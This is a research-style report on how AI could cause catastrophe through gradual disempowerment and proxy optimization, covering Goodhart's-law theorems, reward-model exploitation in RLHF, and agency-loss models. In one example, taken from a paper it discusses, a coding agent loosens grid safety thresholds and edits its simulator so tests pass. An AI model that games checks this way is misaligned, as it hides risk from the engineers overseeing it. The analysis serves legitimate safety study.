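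AI could make institutions less responsive to people by replacing officials as well as taxpayers. A tax inspector can refuse to harass an opposition newspaper, so a leader who wants it harassed has to find enough inspectors who will comply. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that a perfectly obedient AI bureaucracy would let leaders get around this check. It adds that AI agents could help citizens by detecting manipulation and organizing people against governments or companies that overreach.

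Votes don't depend on anyone's labor, but they only give people control if voters understand what they are deciding and officials carry out those decisions. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how both conditions could fail while elections continue. In its account, public outrage jumps from issue to issue, which makes human deliberation look slow and inefficient. Governments hand more decisions to AI, officials lose practice, and eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge the AI's recommendations. Each step is believable, but the paper only argues for this chain and doesn't estimate how likely any step is.

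### How failure spreads

If one system stops serving people, they can try to use another to repair it. Workers who lose their wages could vote to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. *Position* argues that the same pressures would weaken this remedy. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, get rules that let them replace more people, and profit further. In the example city, the council depends on the data centers for its budget, so it hesitates to tax them. The owners pay for the AI-written local news, which reports that the tax would drive them away. Residents who might have organized against this learn about it from the same news source.

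But losses of influence can reinforce each other and still level off. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, on a 100-point scale. If every loss in one system causes a loss half as large in the next, the further losses are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20. If every loss instead causes one 10 percent larger, the total grows until people have no influence left. Both cases are consistent with the claim that the systems make each other worse, and nobody has measured which is closer to the truth.

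The effects can also be helpful. In Carvalho's history, for example, economic hardship led to political pressure, and governments repaired some of the damage through welfare states. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that governments feared workers partly because they needed them, but this means that the best historical evidence comes from societies where governments still needed workers.

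### Attempts to model the loss

No experiment has tested the whole argument, and it is hard to see how one could. Researchers have instead tried to define the loss of influence precisely enough to track it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a question by agreeing. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any single member would stop it from being decisive.

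On a five-person planning committee with majority rule, it takes three votes to decide a question. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three remaining people can still decide without them. If AI systems take three seats, they can decide everything without a person, and the two remaining people need an AI's vote to decide anything. Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. Human disenfranchisement means that fewer people take part in the decision, as when the city cuts the committee to one official. In agenda control, all five members may still be human, but software picks which 3 of 50 proposals they see.

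Agenda control would be the hardest route for people to notice. Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that people wouldn't know about the options the AI had left out. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. The researchers are also developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

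In the model's formal end state, one minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so who belongs to the coalition matters as much as whether it exists. The model does not show that societies are heading toward this state. Boudreaux argues separately from the model that it might be irreversible, because AI systems in control would have to hand power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

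*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill. In its simulations, people who start out capable and independent stay that way until AI capability passes a threshold, and then their skill collapses. People who start out dependent never recover, even at levels of AI capability where the first group kept its skills. If that is right, reducing AI's capability afterward wouldn't be enough to restore people's skills. The evidence is thin, because the paper fits its model to the decline in average mathematics scores among 15-year-olds in OECD countries from 2003 to 2022, and nearly all of that decline happened before students had chatbots.

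### Compared with Christiano's account

Christiano's Part I and *Gradual Disempowerment* both describe a slow loss of control, but in Part I the AI systems optimize the proxies, while in *Gradual Disempowerment* institutions do, by pursuing profit and revenue. Each AI system may do what its operator asks and meet its local goals while society as a whole drifts away from serving people. *Position* says that disempowerment could happen "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a clearer case of non-adversarial proxy failure than Part I, where a policing system might hide its failures on purpose. Critics dispute whether people with obedient AI would let themselves be disempowered.

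Kulveit and colleagues improve most on Christiano's argument by explaining why people would hand decisions to AI at scale, which Part I mostly assumes. They describe who gains from doing so in companies, governments and cultural life, and why those who hold back lose ground. They also give a new reason why correction might fail. Christiano's city can't fix its policing because nobody can tell whether crime is rising. Residents of the data-center city may know that the police neglect them and still have no way to make the council care, so better measurement would do little to help them.

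The argument is less specific about how much optimization the catastrophe requires. In this argument, AI can improve in small steps, but it still has to become good enough to replace people in almost every role that gives them leverage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of a gradual catastrophe tend to assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

It is also unclear whether people's loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanently losing every realistic means of regaining it, and notes that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect the means of recovery to weaken, but even weak means may work if people have centuries to use them.

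*Position* distinguishes an outcome in which people merely have less power than AI from a worse one in which they can no longer meet their basic needs. It argues that extinction could plausibly follow because human flourishing takes a lot of resources. Extinction would require whoever or whatever controlled those resources to have other uses for nearly all of them and no reason to set aside even a small share for people.

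## When optimizing a proxy does unlimited harm

The first of the six premises, that the proxy and the true goal diverge, is easy to accept but gives little reason by itself to expect a catastrophe. That depends on how much of the true goal people can lose when an AI optimizes the proxy as far as it can. Researchers have proved theorems about this loss for proxies that omit things people value and for proxies that measure the right thing with some error.

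### A proxy that leaves things out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a person who wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot. The person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. True value, U(s), goes up whenever one attribute goes up and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so a state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that also goes up with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ. The person can't write down everything they care about, so they give the robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, with J < L. The robot then keeps changing the world until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value.

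Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the proxy omits. If the world settles into a final state s*, then for every omitted attribute k:

s*ₖ = bₖ

Every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them ended up above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the world could not have reached its final state. This happens even if the robot has no hostility toward the omitted attributes and no plan concerning the person.

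Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommender whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100, and the proxy counts only the first two. Suppose the recommender starts with values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As it shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, and the total falls to 14.1. This is over-optimization, but the damage is small, since users end up with a site only somewhat worse than the one they started with.

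Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage has no such limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call a problem u-costly if full optimization is guaranteed to bring true value down to u or lower. They prove that two statements are equivalent:

- For every u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
- For every u, every proxy of this kind and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if bₖ < B, optimization is u-costly.

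A compact set is one that is closed and bounded. Here the condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The second statement means that, for any level of disaster, if just one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimizing the proxy will produce a disaster at least that bad, whatever algorithm the robot uses.

Because of the order of those clauses, the theorem doesn't imply that harm is infinite in any particular world. If the lower bounds are fixed, true value can't fall below its level when every attribute is at its bound. Harm is "unlimited" only in the sense that it grows as large as the lower bounds allow.

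### A worked example

The following numbers are an original calculation and do not come from the paper. A region has 4 square kilometers of land, which it divides among factories, data centers, farms and reservoirs. The people there value each use at the natural logarithm of its area, so the first hectare of farmland is worth much more to them than the hundredth. In symbols:

U = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄, where e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃ + e^s₄ ≤ 4

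If each use has 1 square kilometer, every attribute is ln 1 = 0 and the true value is 0, the maximum possible for the region. The proxy is s₁ + s₂, which includes only factories and data centers.

Suppose the attributes for farms and reservoirs can't fall below −10, which corresponds to about 45 square meters of each. Theorem 1 implies that full optimization pushes both to this bound. Factories and data centers then get almost 2 square kilometers each, so the proxy rises from 0 to 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, while true value falls to 1.39 − 20, or about −18.6. If the lower bound is −100 instead, true value falls to about −198.6, which is 180 points lower, and the proxy is less than 0.00005 higher.

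The example satisfies the compactness condition because no attribute can rise above ln 4 (about 1.39), so the others can't make up for one that falls far. For instance, every attribute is above −21 in any feasible state with a true value of at least −20.

The harm disappears if the constraint instead limits the sum of the attributes themselves, so that s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ ≤ 0. The robot can lower the two omitted attributes to −10 each and use what this frees to raise the counted ones by 20 in total. True value, the sum of all four, stays at 0, even if the omitted attributes fall to −100. The compactness condition fails here because the set of states exactly as good as the starting point is unbounded.

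The two constraints differ in whether there are diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), roughly the true value people get from spending a little more of the resource on it. Their Proposition 1 gives sufficient conditions for compactness. The main one is that an attribute's sensitivity never rises as the attribute grows, and eventually shrinks toward zero. In the land example, once farms are down to 45 square meters, a little extra land would do people about 44,000 times as much good if used for farms instead of factories, but the proxy gives the robot no reason to move land from factories to farms.

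### How much the assumptions matter

Theorem 2 of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) is less surprising than it first looks. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, one reviewer restated the theorems in plain prose to show how simple they are. In that restatement, Theorem 2 says that optimization does unlimited damage unless the world can move arbitrarily far without unlimited damage. The reviewer thought the result followed mostly from assuming that more of every attribute is always better and always takes resources. The theorem is still useful because it turns an intuition into exact conditions, but anyone who uses it to predict a catastrophe has to show that those conditions hold.

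One doubtful condition is that omitted attributes always compete with counted ones. A commenter on the blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected that the model has no room for efficiency gains, such as when a person who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason moves to their bed. The objection is a little too strong, since the model allows the world to start with unused resources, and the robot can improve some things without worsening others until those run out. But the model keeps the limit on resources fixed, and capable AI might raise it a great deal.

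Growth offsets only part of the harm, though. Suppose AI gives the region in the example a hundred times as much land, 400 square kilometers. With a lower bound of −10, true value after full optimization rises only from −18.6 to −9.4, because all the new land goes to factories and data centers. Keeping 1 square kilometer for farms and 1 for reservoirs would lower the proxy by just 0.01 and raise true value to about 10.6. In a rich world, then, protecting what the proxy omits lowers the proxy very little, and a robot with even a slight reason to protect it would do so, but the theorem assumes the robot has no such reason.

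It also assumes that the proxy never changes and that the robot never stops early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people who keep updating the proxy can benefit from the same kind of robot. In the land example, a robot that stopped at 90 percent of the possible gain in the proxy would lower true value to about −2.8 instead of −18.6. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly proves, in a more general setting, that a sufficiently capable agent with an under-specified proxy causes a catastrophe but a suitably constrained one can still do good.

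A proxy that omits nothing can also go badly wrong, because a small error in what it rewards can cause a large loss. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal. The proxy rewards the goal generously but mistakenly gives a small reward for the intermediate state too. Reaching the goal sends the agent back to the beginning for a very long time, so it earns more on average by staying at the intermediate state forever, like a saver who comes to enjoy having money and never spends any.

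### A proxy with random error

Suppose instead that the proxy covers everything people want but gets it slightly wrong, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

M = G + ξ

Optimization in this model means selection. Someone looks at a huge number of options, keeps only those that score above some threshold on M, and then raises the threshold. The outcome of interest is the average value of G among the remaining options.

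Suppose the goal follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and the error is independent of the goal, so the measure misjudges good and bad options in the same way. If the error is normal too, the options that score highest are both good and lucky, like the top pupils in the exam example, because reaching the same score through quality or luck alone would be much rarer.

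This changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of larger errors falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a standard example. The table, also an original calculation, compares the two cases. In both, the error has mean 0 and variance 3, and the measure has a correlation of 0.5 with the goal before anyone selects on it. The heavy-tailed error follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

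| Options kept | Average goal, normal error | Average goal, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Score above 5 | 1.41 | 0.63 |
| Score above 10 | 2.59 | 0.31 |
| Score above 100 | 25 | 0.03 |

With normal error, selecting harder on the proxy keeps improving the results. With heavy-tailed error, it helps at first but then stops helping, and eventually the remaining options are no better than ones picked at random. A goal value of 10 or more has a probability below 1 in 10²³, while an error of 10 or more has a probability of about 1 in 1,000, so nearly every option with an enormous score is an ordinary one that the proxy has badly overrated.

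El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe such cases by the correlation between M and G among the options that survive selection. They speak of a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation is close to zero and a strong one when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, changed the definitions so that they depend mainly on the goal itself:

| Regime | As selection on the proxy gets harder |
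|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The goal rises to its maximum, and the proxy stays correlated with it. |
| Benign | The goal rises to its maximum, although the correlation falls to zero. |
| Weak | The goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The goal falls to its minimum. |

By these definitions, the normal column of the earlier table is benign and the heavy-tailed column is weak. A correlation can vanish while the goal keeps rising because the survivors all have nearly the same score, so the small differences among their scores are little help in identifying the best one.

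The heavy-tailed column would count as strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's older definition, since past a certain threshold a higher score goes with a lower goal. They explain this reversal with a goal between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. Suppose the density of the error falls with its fifth power and the threshold is 10. An option with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 10 to reach the threshold, and such errors average 13.3. An option with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 9, and those average 12, so its total score averages 13, which is lower than the worse option's 13.3.

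For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, choosing anything narrower than the top 49 percent can backfire. A correlation of 0.99 would allow choosing the top 14 percent, and choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds depend on the distribution of the goal as well as that of the error. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail too, though a thinner one than the error's, selection didn't begin to backfire until it reached about 1 option in 4 million.

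### Useless is not catastrophic

In all these cases the error is independent of the goal, so selection can't push the average goal value below where it started. A better option is always at least as likely to pass the threshold as a worse one, so at worst selection makes no difference. The heavy-tailed column of the table rises from 0 to 0.93 and then falls back toward 0, but it can't fall below 0 while the error is independent.

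Weak Goodhart therefore makes optimization useless. A company that spends a billion dollars improving a score and gets an average product has wasted the money, but nobody is worse off than if it had picked a product at random. A civilization full of such companies would be inefficient but far from extinction.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. Developers first train a reward model to predict how people would rate an answer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. They usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot strays from the model they started with. The penalty uses KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is meant to keep the chatbot close enough to the original that it can't do much to exploit errors in the reward model.

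Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed. For example, a chatbot could behave as before 9,999 times out of 10,000 and otherwise produce an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average reward would rise by 100, although its behavior would have hardly changed and it would be no more useful. If the errors are heavy-tailed enough, some behavior like this can reach any average reward you name while keeping the KL divergence as small as you like. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, loosening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

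The theorem shows that such behavior is possible, but Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to produce something else. They checked two open reward models and found that the scores looked light-tailed, so the errors probably were too. This is weak evidence about current systems, because both models were small by today's standards and nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Capping the reward would rule out the problem, but caps have drawbacks. With capped rewards, for example, a trading system would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

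A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the post that grew into this paper, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up no better off than before isn't very bad. The reader could imagine an AI company taking the theorem as proof that even the worst case is harmless. One of the researchers replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model losing one skill while learning another, and that they didn't mean a global catastrophe.

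The researcher added that "no better than before" is reassuring only if the starting point is safe. For today's chatbots it mostly is, since an untuned model can't do much damage. But if the options are plans from a system that could transform the world, a randomly chosen plan might be a disaster. Weak Goodhart would then be dangerous, but the danger would come from letting a random plan from such a system go ahead. Optimizing the proxy would only have failed to remove that danger.

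### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption, but it is usually false. Another commenter on the post gave the example of smiling faces, which are a good sign of happiness until the world contains far more artificial faces than people. Similarly, a skilled judge's opinion of a research proposal is ordinarily informative, but it could become worthless if the proposal was written to manipulate the judge. In both examples, strong optimization leads to the cases where the measure is least accurate.

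Much worse outcomes are possible when the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average goal value of the selected options falls without limit as the selection threshold rises. The measure looks well behaved, because the error averages zero and has the same modest variance at every goal value. But the error has a thicker tail at lower goal values, which makes extreme errors more likely there, so extreme scores come mostly from among the worst options. Raising the threshold selects worse and worse options, and the average keeps falling because the example has no worst option.

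Majka and El-Mhamdi found that dependence matters less when the goal and the error are jointly normal. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. For a high threshold m, the average goal of the survivors is approximately:

m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

The average rises with m as long as a + c, the covariance between the goal and the measure, is positive. So in this setting, a proxy that starts out positively correlated with the goal never becomes harmful, however strongly it is optimized. If optimizing a proxy does harm at the extreme, it also does harm from the start, and people would have a good chance of noticing.

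That reassurance depends on the exact shape of the normal distribution, and light tails alone aren't enough. Kwa and colleagues describe a measure that is perfectly accurate for very good and very bad options but has normally distributed errors for ordinary ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Removing the errors for excellent options stops strong selection from finding them, because nearly all the options that survive are ordinary ones that happened to score well, and their average value can't get much above 1.

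Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example in which the goal falls from an average of 1 toward its minimum of 0. Low values of the goal tend to come with large errors. In one version, the options that score above 100 on the proxy have an average goal value of about 0.0001. With a thinner-tailed error, that average is about 0.00000001, so heavy tails aren't always worse. How the error is related to the goal can matter more than how often large errors happen. This is strong Goodhart by definition, but people lose only the value they started with, because the goal can't go below 0.

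El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like whatever it shows them. The measure underestimated how quickly this happens. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions of the recommender, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' satisfaction, which most companies would be pleased with. The version with the highest score on the measure, 61,099, scored only 986 on satisfaction, while the best version for users scored 56,539 on satisfaction. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat such a simple simulation as strong evidence, but it does show how a dependent error could arise without contrived mathematics, since a recommender that changes its users also changes the accuracy of whatever its designers tested it on.

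In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) go further and argue that strong Goodhart is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Human preferences are complicated, so the gap between a proxy and what people want can grow in many directions, and it would take luck for that gap to have a thinner tail than the goal. Because nobody can write the goal down, developers can't calculate in advance where optimization will start to do harm. The paper concludes that they need to limit optimization.

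The point about prediction is sound and a good reason for caution, but the claim about the default is weaker. If we don't know the shape of the error, any of the regimes could apply, and the theorems cover a handful of distributions chosen partly because they could be solved. People also don't have to locate the turning point in advance if they can see results on the true goal getting worse and stop in time.

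### Harms with a floor

In both the land example and El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, harm is unlimited only because what people value can keep falling without limit. Many real losses are limited by what people put in. A recommender can take at most 24 hours of a user's day. An investor who buys shares with savings can lose at most those savings. A charity that optimizes a meaningless measure of impact can waste at most its whole budget. Such failures can still be very harmful, and the harm adds up if they happen in enough places.

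Other floors are much lower, because people can't live without the thing that the proxy omits. The amount of farmland or oxygen can't go below zero, but everyone would die well before it reached zero. Extinction is also a floor, and the logarithms in the land example exaggerate the harm beyond it. An attribute of −100 corresponds to a farm far smaller than an atom, and by then nobody would be left for whom −100 was worse than −50.

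Harm that is mathematically limited can still be an existential catastrophe if reaching the limit destroys most of the value of humanity's future. Running out of something essential to life would do that. Permanent loss of all human influence over society could also do it, if people fared badly afterwards. Suffering may be the one harm without an obvious limit, since there is no clear bound on how many people could live badly or for how long.

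This distinguishes the stories more sharply than the general statement that their proxies diverge. The Production Web's objectives leave out food, water and air, which compete directly with production for land and materials, so that story comes close to meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. A police department that optimizes complaint counts leaves out actual crime. Crime can get very bad, but the city would survive, and its residents could move away or vote for a new council. Christiano's story becomes existential only if the proxies also erode people's ability to notice problems and act on them, because that is the omitted attribute that can fall far enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

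## How capable the optimizer has to be

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems assume the optimizer runs until it can't raise the proxy any further. Real systems stop short of that, so anyone predicting catastrophe also has to show that the optimization would be strong enough to cause it. Christiano and Critch mostly assumed this. The most direct formal treatment is *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy (March 2026). Under certain conditions, its main theorem puts a lower bound on how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to optimize it safely.

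In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent works on software for an energy grid, with an objective that favors fewer outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It also modifies the simulator so that its code keeps passing the simulation tests. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. Engineers could forbid both changes once they knew about them, and the paper grants that no single failure is inevitable, but there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

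### What the theorem says

A consequentialist objective rewards outcomes, regardless of how the agent behaved to reach them. For the coding agent, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data, and logs from testing and using the code. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A fully capable agent knows exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected reward. The theorem uses these quantities, with true rewards of at most 1:

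| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Contemporary value, V₀ | The average true reward from the best uninformed policy, meaning one chosen without knowing how this environment works or exactly what the designer wants |
| Primordial value, V̄ | The average true reward when a fully capable agent optimizes an objective that contains no information about what the designer wants |
| Catastrophe threshold, V† | A level between V̄ and V₀, below which the result counts as a catastrophe |
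| Performance, V̂ | The average true reward when a fully capable agent optimizes the proxy |
| Information, I(r*; r̂) | The number of bits that the proxy r̂ conveys about the true reward r* |

Theorem 1 has two main conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The true reward must also be independent of what the agent is able to bring about. If performance still reaches the threshold, so that V̂ ≥ V†, then:

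I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, meaning the probability that a fully capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and V† must be at least V̄ + σ̄/2. D measures how far the threshold is from what an uninformative objective would achieve:

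D(a, b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b))

A safe proxy therefore needs at least this many bits. With any fewer, a fully capable agent performs below the threshold on average.

### Why a safe proxy needs so much information

The paper explains the proof with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. The numbers below are this report's, not the paper's. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, and the agent will be able to bring about only those in one group. The designer has to write the proxy before learning which group that is.

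The agent will produce whichever outcome in that group the proxy ranks highest. To be reliably safe, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in nearly every group, although only one group will turn out to matter. A proxy written with no information would rank a safe outcome first in 1 group in 1,000. Raising that to half the groups takes at least D(0.5, 0.001), or about 4 bits, per group. (The σ̄/2 term isn't needed in this simple case.) The total across all groups is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte.

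The factor 1/p is thus the length of a contingency plan. The proxy has to identify a good future for the grid, then the next best one in case the first turns out to be impossible, and so on. For the coding agent, the paper suggests that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and that the plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which is more than any designer could supply.

That estimate is much less secure than the theorem. The theorem counts the bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe one completely. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, picking one out takes about 10 bits, however long its description is. Even needing 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, isn't prohibitive. A person who says which of two answers is better supplies at most one bit, so supplying them all this way would take at least 4 million comparisons.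 But language models also learn a great deal about what people want from the text they train on. Whether the requirement is impossible or just demanding depends on how rare safe outcomes are and how hard it is to predict which ones the agent could reach, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

### Why clumsy behavior is safe in the model

An agent that typed random characters into the grid's software would produce code that didn't run, and the grid would keep operating as before. That would be a fairly good result, because engineers have spent decades making the grid work. In the model, too, most policies can be safe even if most outcomes aren't. Unsafe outcomes are hard to reach by accident, and only an agent with detailed knowledge of the environment would find the unusual sequence of actions that leads to one. The paper therefore attributes the danger to extraordinary competence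 rather than incompetence.

The safety of random behavior depends on the environment, however. In a follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out that an agent acting at random in Minecraft would barely affect a player-built city, but that random actions could do great damage in other environments. A chemical plant's control room might be one. Even an incompetent agent can cause a disaster where people have already connected software to dangerous equipment, though that would be an ordinary accident rather than over-optimization.

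### The right amount of optimization

The second main result, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law, concerns an agent that optimizes its proxy only partway. The agent starts with P₀, an even spread over the policies that look best to someone without information. It then shifts toward policies with higher proxy scores, but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting spread. The penalty is the same KL divergence that developers use when they train chatbots. The probability of each policy π ends up proportional to:

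P₀(π) × e^(λ × expected proxy reward of π)

λ is the optimization pressure. At zero, the agent keeps its starting spread of policies, and as λ grows, it concentrates on the policies with the highest scores. Theorem 3 requires that the starting policies, which look equally good in advance, have some chance of differing in fact. Under that condition, for any amount of information, however small, some proxy containing no more than that amount beats the contemporary value at some positive λ.

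The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. When λ rises slightly from zero, true value rises at a rate proportional to the variance in true value among the starting policies, so a little optimization must help. The proof doesn't establish how much optimization helps or how soon it stops helping.

An invented example shows how quickly the outcome could change as the optimizer becomes more capable. Half of the possible plans for the grid software have a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0.5. Nearly all the others have a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 0.6. One plan in a million gets a proxy score of 3 by loosening the safety thresholds, but it ends in a blackout and has a true value of 0.

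| Optimization pressure, λ | Average true value | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 0.595 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.453 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.032 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.001 | 99.9% |

The average is highest at a λ of about 3.5, where the chance of a blackout is only about 0.2 percent. Engineers who increased the pressure gradually and watched the results would see steady improvement up to that point, and probably no blackouts unless they ran many trials. The best λ depends on how bad a blackout is, and would fall to about 0.9 if a blackout had a value of −1,000 instead of 0.

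### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem applies to a proxy that the designer writes once, before the agent learns about its environment. In the simple case, a designer who could wait to learn which group of outcomes was attainable would need about 4 bits instead of 4 million. The paper recommends research on objectives that keep changing through feedback on the agent's actions, the agent's questions to the designer, and evidence the agent gathers about what the designer wants. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that people actually correct as it works.

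The assumption that outcomes have independent rewards is also unrealistic, because human preferences follow patterns. Someone who dislikes blackouts in January will dislike them in June. Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known clusters. Outcomes in a cluster share one reward, which is still independent of the other clusters' rewards. The bound keeps the same form, with p now the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

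The paper argues that this wouldn't help much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but that step is questionable. If a cluster contains 10 million outcomes and each has an independent 1 in a million chance of being attainable, the agent can almost certainly reach at least one of them, and the factor 1/p falls from a million to about 1. The true factor is probably somewhere between those two values, which is a very wide range.

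No real system maximizes its objective exactly, either. Maier and colleagues list several reasons: a model can't represent every possible solution, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution available. They don't find this reassuring, because a model trained on limited data may learn to pursue something slightly different from its stated objective. The table also shows that a catastrophe doesn't require exact maximization, since a blackout is already likely at a λ of 8.

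*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* leaves to future work the larger question of whether trained systems pursue objectives in the way its results assume. It notes that developers commonly stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system isn't explicitly maximizing anything while it works, although it may behave as if it were. The paper claims that its results cover any objective that the AI industry's development methods produce, but those results describe what would happen if a capable enough agent pursued those objectives.

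Designers could also avoid rewarding only outcomes. They could forbid the coding agent to edit the simulator, or require a person to approve each change before seeing its results. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which never updates an agent on outcomes beyond a short time horizon and instead uses approval to guide it toward longer-term goals. The agent then has no incentive to develop an elaborate plan for later reward. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented language models from learning multi-step tricks, including in a software-testing task. Approval is also a proxy, and it works only as well as the approver understands the change.

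### Whether most optimized outcomes are worthless

The bound is demanding only if the primordial value is very low, meaning that a capable agent with an unrelated objective would leave almost nothing of value. An agent that rearranged the whole world to suit its objective would plausibly do this. It is less obvious that the grid agent would, because it has reasons to preserve power stations and the engineers who repair them, at least while it depends on them.

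Marklund and colleagues came to see a problem here themselves. They had used a maximally competent agent with an unrelated objective as a benchmark in an early version of the March paper. In the November follow-up they call that definition problematic, because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. They replace it with two reference points. Baseline value is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. Orthogonal value comes from a sequence of states that is unrelated to human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution. Performance is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if:

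performance ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

In a small grid world example, baseline value is about 7.8 and orthogonal value is 0, so performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. In Minecraft, a simple distribution might fill a billion cells with blocks at random. That would leave no trace of the player's city, but it would be very unlikely to produce a city the player detests, so the outcome is much better than what a malicious agent would cause. The new definition is clearer because it doesn't require guessing what a competent agent would achieve. For the same reason, it can't be used to show that a capable agent with a flawed proxy would perform that badly.

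A separate model requires no assumption about how the rewards of outcomes are distributed, but its conclusion is weaker. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, imagine researchers who test how often an agent's values disagree with human values and deploy it if the rate is low enough. In their example, an agent controls two railroad switches with four possible combined settings, one of which makes two trains crash. An agent that agrees with people about the other three settings but rates the crash highest disagrees only a quarter of the time. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so an agent could pass a test that allowed one disagreement in a million and still choose the crash.

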